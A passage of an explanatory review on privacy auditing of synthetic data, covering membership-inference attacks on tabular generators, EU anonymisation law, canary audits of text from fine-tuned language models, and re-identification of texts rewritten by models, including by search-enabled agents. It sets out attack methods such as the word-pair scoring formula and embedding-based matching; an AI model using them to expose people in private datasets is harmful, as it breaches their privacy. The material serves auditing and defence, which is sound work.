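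Diffusion models produce more realistic tables, but the DCR check missed their leaks too. *The DCR Delusion* trained ten models of each of two types and generated one dataset from each model. All 20 datasets passed. The researchers then ran the winning attacks from the MIDST competition on 200 members and 200 non-members per model, and counted the members that scored above every non-member. Guessing would find about 0.5% of members. An attacker with only the synthetic data found more than 5% of members on most datasets and more than 10% on some. An attacker who also had the trained model found more than 20% on all ten datasets from one type and on over half of those from the other. With only 200 non-members per model, an attack that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of around 1%.

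Across the diffusion models, the correlations between average DCR and attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. At 0.47, the more distant files were, if anything, easier to attack. Some researchers report the average DCR as a score and treat a larger distance as better protection, which should produce a strongly negative correlation. Each observed correlation rests on only ten datasets, though, and would need to exceed about 0.63 in size to stand out from chance, so the evidence is too thin to exclude a moderate relationship in either direction.

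*The DCR Delusion* also reports no correlation between distance and risk across individual targets for BayNet on Adult. The source datasets differed by only one record, so the average distance could hardly vary between targets. The result confirms that one average cannot rank individuals, but it doesn't test whether DCR can rank generators.

### What distance can detect

Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, reach a more favourable conclusion about privacy metrics in general. They deliberately built risk into synthetic data by copying in a known share of real records, overfitting the generator or changing its differential privacy setting. Most of the metrics they tested rose and fell with the risk.

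The two findings are compatible. Copying 20% of the source records into a file affects one row in five, which a distance check is very likely to detect. The leaks in *The DCR Delusion* affected particular people and involved no copying. A failed distance check is therefore good evidence of a problem, and a publisher loses almost nothing by running one. Many researchers do not run even this check. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers in which 78 used synthetic data for privacy but only 39 measured privacy.

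Publishing the distance scores is also risky. According to *The DCR Delusion*, Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that an attacker who can repeatedly query a generator and its scores may be able to reconstruct entire source records.

### ReMIA, a cheaper attack

Scassola and colleagues designed ReMIA (Relative Membership Inference Attack) for publishers who want more than a distance check but find shadow models too computationally demanding. Each target record belongs to one of two source datasets, and the attacker must determine which. Suppose the clinic has 1,500 records.

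1. The tester splits them at random into three groups of 500: A, B and a shared group.
2. The tester trains the generator once on A plus the shared group, and once on B plus the shared group.
3. Each trained generator produces a synthetic table.
4. A neural network learns to tell rows of the first table from rows of the second. Training continues until its AUC on these synthetic rows reaches 0.99, by which point it has largely memorised them.
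5. The network then receives the real records from A and B, without labels, and guesses which training set each belonged to. The AUC of these guesses, after some smoothing, is the ReMIA score.

Memorising the synthetic rows, normally a fault in a classifier, makes this test more sensitive. If Carla is in group A and the generator has fitted her record too closely, the first table will contain slightly too many rows like hers. The classifier learns to associate such rows with the first table and assigns her record to A. If the tables contain no trace of individuals, it should assign real records to the correct group about half the time.

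The procedure needs two runs of the generator instead of 1,200, and extra data no larger than one training set. In their main experiments, Scassola and colleagues left out the shared group, so the two training sets did not overlap. The generators ranked in almost the same order when the sets shared half their records.

They tried ReMIA on 33 combinations of generator and dataset and counted a risk as detected if the score exceeded 0.5 in all four repetitions. ReMIA detected a risk in 24 combinations, and their version of the DCR check did so in three. An uninformative score centred on 0.5 would meet this standard by chance in about two of the 33. When they copied part of the source data into a file, the ReMIA score closely followed the highest value that any membership attack could reach.

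The table shows some of the scores on Adult. The last two columns give the AUC of a shadow-model attack, first on a person of average isolation and then on the most isolated person.

| Generator | DCR check | ReMIA | Attack, typical person | Attack, most isolated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aindo | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Synthpop | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
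| BayNet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

This DCR check did flag BayNet on Adult, which passed every time in *The DCR Delusion*. The two teams compared distances differently and probably used different settings. In this study the attack scored 0.82 even on a typical person, whereas in *The DCR Delusion* it scored below 0.6 on four in five people.

ReMIA's main weakness is that a few badly exposed people barely affect its score, which is an average over everyone in the two groups. In the first two rows, Aindo and PrivBayes have nearly the same ReMIA score, but PrivBayes exposed the most isolated person far more. Across all the experiments, ReMIA had a correlation of 0.64 with attacks on typical people and only 0.17 with attacks on the most isolated, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. A publisher could use ReMIA to reject a leaky generator, but a low score would not show that a file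 containing someone like Carla is safe.

Scassola and colleagues acknowledge that ReMIA gives up some realism for speed, since no real attacker would receive two tables made this way. They add that the score depends on the network's design, and suggest that future work concentrate on outliers. Their employer, Aindo, would benefit from a fast test that buyers trust. The results do not unduly favor the company, however, because ReMIA found a leak in Aindo's generator that the DCR check had missed. Aindo staff also led the study by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, so both studies would benefit from independent replication.

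### The legal test of anonymity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that can call its synthetic table anonymous may share it much more freely. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person in them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology involved.

In 2014 a working party of European regulators broke this test down into three risks, which Plasencia Palacios and colleagues summarise. Singling out means isolating records that identify an individual. Linking means connecting two records about the same person or group, in one dataset or across two. Inference means deducing, with significant probability, someone's value for one attribute from other attributes.

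The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the working party, adopted a revised version for consultation in July 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are safely anonymous if they meet three criteria: they contain no unique combination of values that relates to one individual, nobody can link them to other records of the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from them. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but establishing this requires further analysis.

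The draft's section on inference matters most for synthetic data, which it mentions by name. An inference counts against a release only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the released data rather than general knowledge. Learning from a health table that smokers get lung cancer would not count. Discovering that someone was in the source data can count, as in the draft's example of a dataset that reveals who belongs to a rowing club. Revealing who attended an addiction clinic would be much more serious.

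The draft recommends tracing how an attacker reached the inference. If that is impossible, the tester can compare two versions of the release, one made with the person's records and one without. If the inference works only on the first, it came from that person's data. The membership game uses the same comparison, and a shadow-model attack repeats it many times.

A distance check cannot replace that comparison, because the tester runs the generator only once and never observes what a person's absence would change. A percentile also does not fit the legal standard. The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, though not zero, for everyone in the dataset, and it treats an identification technique as successful even if it works against only one person. ReMIA comes closer, since it compares two releases, but it swaps hundreds of people at once and reports one average.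 A publisher could include a passed distance check in the documentation the draft calls for, as evidence against wholesale copying, but the check would not support a claim that the table is anonymous.

A successful membership attack does not settle the legal question either. The draft requires a result reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. In one of its examples, an attacker infers the salaries of a large workforce, but the inference is reliable for only one employee, and the attacker cannot tell which one. That does not violate the criterion. With an AUC of 0.6, an attacker does better than guessing but may not be able to trust any single verdict. The "Holland-Netherlands" record is different because the value never appears without that person, so an attacker who sees it can be almost certain that the person was included.

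Sidley's law-firm summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), also notes that the same dataset can legally be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A table that a hospital sends to one secure laboratory may therefore pass where the same table on a public website would fail. But publishers cannot simply dismiss attacks as unrealistic. The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation. It also says that most known attack techniques run on ordinary hardware and that AI agents will probably make them even cheaper.

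These rules are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the 2014 opinion remains in place until a final version replaces it. EU legislators are also revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, but they must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

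## Text generated by a fine-tuned language model

Discharge letters and customer complaints have no columns to compare, so tests designed for tables do not apply to them directly. An organisation that wants to share such texts can fine-tune a language model on them, that is, continue a general model's training on the private collection. It then uses the model to generate new texts of the same kind and releases those, but not the model. The claim is that this protects the source texts, because no released text belongs to a real person and no outsider can query the model.

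Researchers already knew that someone who can query a language model can sometimes get it to repeat passages from its training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested the claim of safety by measuring how much an attacker can learn from the generated text alone.

### Planting the canaries

Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on public datasets that stood in for private ones. The datasets were about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2), 120,000 news articles (AG News) and 100,000 sentence pairs (SNLI). They trained for one pass over each dataset with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Each training text followed a short prompt, such as "This is a news article about Sport:". They then used the same prompts to generate as many new texts as the source data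 contained. The generated text was useful as training data. A classifier trained on the generated reviews labelled 91.5% of real reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

Each test used 1,000 canaries, most of them 50 words long. Some were real reviews or articles set aside from the collection. A language model wrote the others, with settings that made the wording unusual. One example in the slides by Meeus and colleagues begins "When in comes times of turmoil... whats on sale". A coin flip decided whether each canary entered the training data, so about half did. Each of these was included several times, usually 12 or 16, to make any leak large enough to measure.

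The study compared two attackers. One could obtain the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigned to the words of each canary, and the other had only the generated text. Both also had four reference models, or shadow models, trained on the same collection, with each canary included in the training data of exactly two. Meeus and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely know this much about the source data, but they wanted a worst-case audit.

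### The word-pair attack

The best text-only attack uses a very simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it.

1. The attacker counts how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, occurs in the released text.
2. From these counts, the attacker estimates the probability of each word in the canary given the previous word, and multiplies the results together.
3. The attacker does the same with text written by each of the four reference models, and averages the four probabilities.
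4. The canary's score is its probability under the released text divided by that average.

The probability of word w after word v is

P(w | v) = (C(v w) + 1) / (C(v) + V),

where C counts occurrences in the text and V is the number of different words in it. Without the added 1, a single pair that never occurred would make the probability of the whole canary zero.

As an example with invented counts, suppose the canary is "slow funny ending", each generated file contains 9,000 different words, and "slow" and "funny" each occur 1,000 times. Both denominators are then 10,000.

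| Text written by | Canary in training data? | "slow funny" | "funny ending" | Probability, in hundred-millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | Yes | 5 | 7 | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| Reference model 2 | Yes | 4 | 9 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Reference model 3 | No | 3 | 7 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Reference model 4 | No | 4 | 5 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Released file | Unknown | 5 | 9 | 6 × 10 = 60 |

The reference average is 40, so the canary scores 60/40, or 1.5, which suggests the canary was in the training data. The released file does not have to contain the full phrase "slow funny ending".

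Like the density ratio in DOMIAS, the division stops the attack from favouring targets that would look probable in any file, which here are canaries made of common word pairs.

Small shifts in probability also compound. A 50-word canary has 49 pairs of adjacent words, and if training on the canary made each pair 1% more likely, the whole text would become 63% more likely.

### Model access compared with text alone

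Meeus and colleagues also tried two attacks that measured similarity to the canary, either by shared words or by meaning, and averaged it over the 25 most similar generated texts. The table gives the AUC of each attack on canaries inserted 12 times.

| Source data | Canaries | Model access | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Real texts | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
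| Film reviews | Unusual texts | Over 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| News | Real texts | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| News | Unusual texts | Over 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Sentence pairs | Real texts | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Sentence pairs | Unusual texts | Over 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The generated text leaks information about the training data, so withholding the model helps a great deal but does not make a release safe. Meeus and colleagues measured the difference by varying the number of copies of each canary. On the film reviews, a canary inserted 16 times was about as exposed through the text as one inserted twice was through the model. At low false positive rates, and on the news articles, its exposure was closer to that of a canary inserted once. A canary therefore needed roughly 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

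The highest text-only AUC in the study was 0.77, on sentence pairs, but the team had given those canaries a label, "canary", that no real record carried. With ordinary labels, the same kind of canary scored 0.53 (last row of the table). A private record would not normally have its own label, so 0.74 is a better guide to what the attack can do.

### Why the strangest canaries leave the least trace

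Testers who attack a model directly usually plant the oddest text they can as canaries. They measure oddness by perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 31 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 31 equally likely words. Meeus and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100,000, the latter roughly that of random words. With access to the model, the attack kept improving as the canaries became stranger. With only the generated text, it improved at first, then declined until it was no better than guessing.

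The reason is that a language model generates one word at a time, each based on the words before it. An attacker with model access can feed in the canary's words in order and read off the probability the model assigns to each one, so the model doesn't have to generate them. In ordinary use, it does. When prompted for a sports article, the model starts the way sports articles usually start. It may have memorised what follows a canary's bizarre opening, but it hardly ever generates that opening. The sampling rule in this study made that even less likely, because at each step it excluded the least probable words, which together made up at most 5% of the total probability.

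A good canary for testing generated text must therefore be odd enough for the model to memorise and ordinary enough for it to start writing. Meeus and colleagues built such canaries by having a language model continue the opening words of a real text in an unusual way. They held the canaries' overall perplexity at about 31, so those with longer familiar openings had stranger endings. The table shows how the word-pair attack performed on canaries inserted 16 times.

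| Length of familiar opening | Film reviews, AUC | Film reviews, found at 1% false positives | News, AUC | News, found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 8.1% | 0.692 | 8.9% |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 5.7% | 0.646 | 5.3% |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 6.9% | 0.716 | 6.9% |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 6.9% | 0.710 | 5.5% |
| Whole text | 0.741 | 10.1% | 0.676 | 3.9% |

On the film reviews, a 30-word familiar opening raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.760. With about 500 members and 500 non-members, chance can move an AUC by about 0.03 either way, so this improvement is real. The gap between 0.760 and the 0.741 for wholly real texts could easily be luck, as could most of the differences on news. The mixed design didn't find the most members at a false positive rate of 1% on either collection, but this measure is noisy because it allows only about five false positives. There is strong evidence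 that very strange canaries are the wrong test for generated text, but weaker evidence that the mixed design beats ordinary text.

Real private texts may often be mixed in this way. If the invented addiction clinic fine-tuned a model on its case notes, the note about Carla, the vet, might open like all the others and turn unusual only where it mentions painkillers meant for horses. A note that was odd from its first word might leak less through generated text than hers, whereas in tables the most isolated people were usually the most exposed.

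### Why a search for copied passages misses the leak

A publisher might search the generated text for passages copied from the source data, much as publishers of tables run distance checks. Meeus and colleagues counted how many word sequences from each canary appeared in files written by the reference models. The canaries were 50-word film reviews with a familiar 30-word opening, inserted 16 times. Each file held about 685,000 words.

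| Length of sequence | Sequences in each canary | Found in the file, canary in training data | Found in the file, canary left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 50 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 words | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Eight-word sequences from the canaries almost never appeared in the generated text, even though the model had trained on each canary 16 times, so these files would have passed a search for long copied passages. Shorter sequences did appear, but nearly as many appeared when the canary was left out of training, because they are ordinary English. Training on a canary added fewer than two of its 49 word pairs to the file, while the number of pairs that appeared varied by five or six from one canary to the next. To detect the shift, an attacker has to know how often the same pairs would have appeared without the canary, and learns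 this from the reference models.

The two resemblance attacks were weak for a related reason. They search for individual generated texts close to the canary, but the evidence is spread thinly across the whole file. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, concludes that generated text needs specialised audits.

### How far the result carries

The canaries were artificial, or at least artificially repeated. Few private texts appear 12 times word for word, although email signatures, standard letters and notes copied from one visit to the next do repeat. The results for 12 or 16 copies therefore do not measure the risk to a text that appears once. With about 500 canaries at 12 copies each, the training data also contained about 6,000 canary records alongside some 43,000 real film reviews. That many may have made the generator more likely to produce text resembling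 the canaries, an effect that one unusual record would not have.

Other features of the design probably made the leak smaller. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, the team trained it for a single pass, and LoRA adjusted fewer than 11 million parameters. The attack was also crude, since it relied on counting word pairs, and the short texts contained few of them.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) replaced the attack based on pair counts with a much stronger one. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a newer and larger model, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron and had it write 100,000 new ones. The attacker then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original Gemma on the generated emails. If this copy assigns a canary a higher probability than the original Gemma did, the canary was probably in the source data. The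 idea is that a language model can pick up slight changes in topic and phrasing that pair counts miss.

They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 for comparison. They also tried a new way of making canaries, asking Gemma for a plausible Enron email while raising its temperature so that it chose unlikely words more often. The table shows the share of canaries each attack found at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%.

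| Canaries | Copies | Word pairs | Attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Familiar opening, unusual ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| High temperature (2.0) | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random words | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Familiar opening, unusual ending | 3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| High temperature (2.0) | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The comparison puts the word-pair attack at a disadvantage, because Mitchell and colleagues ran it without reference models and so without the division that makes it work. They expect reference models would strengthen both attacks. In the results for the attack model, random words again left little trace, but the high-temperature emails, which look garbled, leaked the most. These emails may also have the mixed shape. The published example at this temperature opens like a normal business email and then becomes incoherent, since each odd word makes the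 next one less likely to make sense.

Mitchell and colleagues also gave the attack model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a canary and asked for the next ten. The model produced an exact or near match significantly more often when the canary had been in the source data. Copied wording can therefore survive in generated text, at least when a larger model was trained on ten copies, and an attacker can recover some of it without knowing the ending.

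The paper's main text describes training the attack model on the generated emails alone, but its pseudocode appears to add the canaries to that training data, which would make the test meaningless. The results fit the main text, because an attack model trained directly on the canaries should have recognised far more than 2% of those with three copies.

The drop from ten copies to three is good news for publishers, as is the remaining gap between the two kinds of access. Mitchell and colleagues found that keeping the model private still gave considerable protection. They did not vary the amount of generated text, so their results do not show whether a larger release would leak more.

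### Real texts that appear once

*SynBench* (2025) had already applied this kind of attack to real records instead of canaries, choosing outliers as targets. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) went further in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on four collections of 604 to 5,102 texts, inserting each target once. They computed 32 signals of membership, based on shared phrases, names and numbers or on similarity of meaning, and reported whichever worked best.

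The table shows the AUC for outliers when the generator had no formal privacy protection. The middle column shows the best result Sun and colleagues got when they reran the attacks from *The Canary's Echo* on the same files.

| Source data | Attacks from *The Canary's Echo* | Best of 32 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts about drug side effects | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Financial news | 0.65 | 0.79 |
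| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| EU legislation | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On the three collections that leaked most, the best attack found 34% to 61% of members while misclassifying at most 5% of non-members as members. An attacker with only the generated text did almost as well as one with reference data. *The Canary's Echo* reported lower detection rates for texts inserted 12 times.

Although each target occurs only once in the data, the model probably saw it about ten times, because the training settings given for this generator specify ten passes. Mistral-7B made one pass over data with 12 or 16 copies, which is a similar number of exposures. A small collection also gives each text more influence. The results suggest that a publisher who trains for many passes on a few thousand documents can expose texts that occur only once, but they do not apply to a single pass over a very large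 collection.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of 32 signals after seeing the answers also overstates the attack's success. When they combined the signals using only separate training examples, as a real attacker would have to, the AUC on the three leakiest collections was still 0.76 to 0.79. The 0.64 for discharge summaries is much less reliable, since the best of many signals would usually exceed 0.5 even if nothing leaked. But among patients with at least eight recorded conditions, the AUC on the same collection reached 0.77.

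On the posts about side effects, randomly chosen targets were as easy to detect as outliers. Sun and colleagues also found that none of the text features they checked (length, unusualness, near-duplicates, rare phrases, and density of names and numbers) reliably predicted how exposed a text was, though their groups of targets were so small that they could have missed a moderate relationship. Fine-tuning with differential privacy greatly reduced the leak, as it had in *The Canary's Echo*, where the word-pair attack then did no better than guessing.

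## Text rewritten by a language model told to leave out personal details

An organisation can also share private texts without training a model on them, by asking a capable language model to rewrite each record without the personal details. This takes one instruction and no machine-learning expertise, and the rewritten text can keep the original's argument or medical history. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) presents a system that replaces sensitive passages with realistic substitutes, and makes the strong claim that developers can then fine-tune models on the result "without memorization risks".

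*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) gave some reason for confidence in this kind of rewriting. In its method, a language model tries to infer attributes such as age or occupation from a text, and its guesses guide the next round of rewriting. The method protected privacy better than widely used industry tools and kept the texts more useful. Giving a model a single instruction to leave out personal details is simpler and common in practice.

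In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested that simpler approach at Google by telling Gemini 3 Flash, one of the company's models, to rewrite records without copying exact sentences or including information that identifies a person. They used six public collections. Three hold texts by real people and firms: 100,000 comments on New York Times articles, 100,000 tweets, and job postings from LinkedIn. The other three describe invented people and include many invented names and account numbers. Finance has 55,940 financial documents, Panorama has 384,789 articles, posts and reviews linked to 9,674 people, and Panorama+ has those people's profiles in list form.

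### Phantom disclosures

Suppose the invented clinic publishes rewritten case notes, and one contains a real patient's phone number. The number may have come from the patient's record. But language models also produce plausible names, numbers and stock phrases on their own, and some of these will match a real person by accident. Amin and colleagues call such a match a phantom disclosure, and their audit estimates how many matches are phantoms.

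1. A coin toss assigns each record to the source half or the holdout half.
2. The generator runs on the source half only.
3. Software lists the details in every record and keeps the rare ones. In the main tests, a detail is rare if only one record contains it.
4. The auditor counts how many rare details from each half appear in the generated text.

A match with the holdout half must be a phantom, because the generator never received that record. Matches with the source half include both phantoms and true disclosures. Because a coin flip assigned each record to a half, phantoms should be about equally common in both, and a large surplus of matches in the source half suggests a leak. The audit needs only one run of the generator and no reference models, unlike the canary method in *The Canary's Echo*.

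### Job postings and financial documents

In the rewritten job postings, Google's detection software found 121 personal details that each matched a single original posting. Of those original postings, 116 were in the source half and 5 were in the holdout half. If the rewriting had carried nothing over from the source half, the auditor would expect about 60 matches in each half.

To allow for luck, Amin and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that a match comes from the source half:

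lower bound = (T − √(½ · Σdᵢ² · ln(1/α))) / ℓ.

T is the number of matches with the source half, ℓ is the number with either half, dᵢ is the number of matched details in record i, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, here 5%. A bound above 0.5 is evidence of a leak. If each of the 121 details is in its own record, every dᵢ is 1 and the calculation is short.

1. The allowance for luck is √(0.5 × 121 × ln 20), or about 13.5.
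2. The bound is (116 − 13.5)/121, or about 0.85.

The paper gives 0.836. The formula produces that figure if, for example, 13 of the postings held two of the details each.

In the Finance collection, 17 of 31 matches came from the source half. The bound is 0.315, so this result is not evidence of a leak. A fair coin tossed 31 times would land heads at least 17 times about 36% of the time. Without a holdout, an auditor would have reported 17 exposed details.

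The bound of 0.836 applies only to the matches, so it is not the share of personal details that got through. The original postings contained about 33,000 unique details, roughly half of them in the source half. Only 116 of those reappeared, or about 0.7%, so Gemini left out more than 99% of the details that the software could recognise. Many of the exposed details probably belonged to recruiters who wanted applicants to contact them, but the same failure rate would be much more serious in a hospital's letters.

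The table shows the number of matches with each half, for personal details and for long strings of text copied word for word.

| Source data | Personal details, source / holdout | Lower bound | Copied strings, source / holdout | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17 / 14 | 0.315 | 26,602 / 1,676 | 0.792 |
| News comments | – | – | 1,358 / 10 | 0.308 |
| Panorama | 37 / 2 | 0.743 | 8,293 / 69 | 0.548 |
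| Panorama+ | 1 / 1 | 0.000 | 23 / 20 | 0.131 |
| Job postings | 116 / 5 | 0.836 | 4,492 / 3,753 | 0.456 |
| Tweets | – | – | 127 / 1 | 0.533 |

The bound for strings in the news comments is weaker than the count of matches suggests (1,358 of 1,368 came from the source half), because one copied passage contains many overlapping strings. A passage of 30 words includes 20 strings of 11 words. A coin toss assigned each whole comment to a half, so strings from the same comment are not independent evidence. Working backwards from the bound, the matches provide about as much evidence as three copied comments of equal length, which would all land in the source half by chance one time in eight.

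The job postings have the opposite pattern, with thousands of copied strings in both halves. Employers use similar wording about benefits and equal opportunities, and Gemini evidently produces it without seeing a particular posting. A publisher who searched the output for copied strings would have found 4,492 from the source half, most of which would probably have appeared even without those postings.

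However, Gemini copied from its source texts in Finance, Panorama and the tweets after Amin and colleagues had told it not to reproduce exact sentences. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) studied how to prevent such copying, using Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. When simply asked to rewrite a document, the model kept between 49% and 60% of the phrases that could lead a search back to the original. Giving it a list of the phrases to change reduced that share to 1% or less. In one of the two tests, this also removed some of the meaning, as the similarity between rewritten and original documents fell from 0.99 to between 0.73 and 0.84 on one measure.

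### How a paraphrase exposes its source

A rewrite can be traced to a person even if it copies nothing from the original. Suppose the clinic's notes contain this sentence: "Carla, 61, Harwick's only vet, began taking painkillers meant for horses after a fall." The model rewrites it as: "A woman in her sixties who treats animals in a small town became dependent on medication from her own practice following an accident." The new sentence leaves out her name, her exact age and the name of the town, so it would pass a search for personal details. It would also pass a search for copied text, because the only word it shares with the original is "a". But it still describes what happened to Carla, and a neighbour who knows about the fall could recognise her.

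An attacker can automate this recognition with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Amin and colleagues compared each original record with the rewritten text closest to it in meaning. The closer the match, the more likely they judged the record to be in the source half. They scored only the 5% of records whose meaning was least like that of any other record. The table gives the AUC of this attack, a similar attack based on copied strings, and the canary method.

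| Source data | Similar meaning | Copied strings | Canary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Tweets | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Job postings | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Panorama+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Panorama | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

On the news comments and tweets, an audit using the canary method would have missed a large leak almost entirely. The comparison is not quite fair, since the canary scores are for planted texts and the other scores are for real ones. But the canary method relies on matching word pairs from the original, and a paraphrase replaces many of them.

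One of the news comments discussed whether FIFA would cancel the titles that Colombian football clubs won while drug traffickers owned them. The closest rewritten text made much the same argument in other words and named the same three clubs. Some matches are less revealing. In Panorama+, the text closest to the profile of an invented British shop worker describes another shop worker with the same surname but a different first name, parents and identity number. Any two profiles of British shop workers might be that similar, so this pair alone proves nothing. The evidence is that, across the whole collection, the source half had closer matches than the holdout half.

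The AUC understates the risk to the unusual commenters. Amin and colleagues also converted the attack's results into a lower bound on ε, the differential privacy parameter, and got 5.28 for the news comments. With half the records in the source data, this means that when the attack identified a commenter as being in that data, it was right at least 99.5% of the time. For that figure to hold with 95% confidence, the attack must have identified about 590 commenters without a mistake, or a larger number with very few. More ordinary comments were harder to trace, and as the researchers added them to the comparison, the difference between records in the source data and those left out shrank in most of the collections.

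Each rewritten record has one real source, as in the SIPP Synthetic Beta. A rewrite that preserves what a comment said will be closer to that comment than to one the model never saw, so a high AUC is partly a sign that the rewriting worked. As with other membership attacks, success reveals only that a text the attacker already has in full was in the collection. This is harmless for comments the newspaper had already published. For the clinic's notes, it matters more what someone with much less information could find out.

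### Finding a person from a few facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, gave the attacker three facts about a person, reworded so that searching for identical phrases would not help. The attacker used an embedding model to find the cleaned-up record that best matched them. One set of records came from descriptions of patients in US medical exam questions, and the other from real conversations with ChatGPT.

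In one test, they had GPT-4o remove personal information from each text and then paraphrase it. The attacker still found the right record for 70% of the patients and 74% of the conversations. With the original texts, the rates were 92% and 97%, so the rewriting prevented only about a quarter of the successful matches. The success rate for patients was 61% when the attacker knew the first three facts about them, which usually include age and sex, and 80% when it knew the last three, often laboratory results. GPT-4o was presumably more likely to recognise an age as personal information than a blood test result.

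Xin and colleagues also scored how much of the original information the matched record revealed, from 0 for everything to 1 for nothing. The rewritten patient descriptions scored 0.83 when measured by wording but only 0.33 when measured by meaning. The wording score is nearly useless as a safety check, because even the untouched originals scored 0.71. That probably happened because the method used to match by wording often picked the wrong record when the attacker's facts were reworded.

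The experiment shows that an attacker does not need the original text. The patients in its exam questions are not real, though, and the attacker already knows three random facts from someone's medical record, which is a lot to know. But a colleague who knew about Carla's job, her fall and her horses would be in a similar position, and would learn the rest of the note.

An attacker who can search the web may not need to know the person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) took its test material from a public set of 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they work with AI. An earlier attack had linked 53 of the transcripts to a particular person or a few people, such as a paper's co-authors. Li and colleagues anonymised those 53 in several ways, then had three language models with web search try to identify the speakers again. To measure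 how useful the anonymised text remained, they checked how much of the information connecting speakers' backgrounds with their views a reader could still recover.

| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
| One short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
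| AURA, adapted to each transcript | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed instruction specified what the model should change and preserve. Text rewritten under it kept more of the content than text rewritten under the short one, and the search models identified about twice as many people from it. A publisher therefore can't assume that a longer, more careful prompt is safer. The speaker's field, employer and current project make an interview interesting to a researcher, but a search engine can use the same facts to find the speaker.

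AURA, the researchers' own system, did best of these methods. It uses a search model to find details that could identify the particular speaker, then masks them and writes vaguer replacements. The result suggests that rewriting can protect speakers much better when it follows a search for identifying details. But AURA does not guarantee protection against a better search model, and one of the three attackers still identified up to seven people. The percentages also do not apply to interviewees in general, because Li and colleagues chose 53 transcripts, about 4% of the full set, whose speakers a model had already identified.

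### Fine-tuning compared with rewriting

Amin and colleagues ran the same audit on ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on the source half of each of the three collections about invented people, then used it to generate new texts. The table shows the personal details in those texts that matched one original record.

| Source data | All matches | Source half | Holdout half (phantoms) | Lower bound |
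|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 763 | 492 | 271 | 0.590 |
| Panorama | 55 | 39 | 16 | 0.544 |
| Panorama+ | 586 | 356 | 230 | 0.556 |

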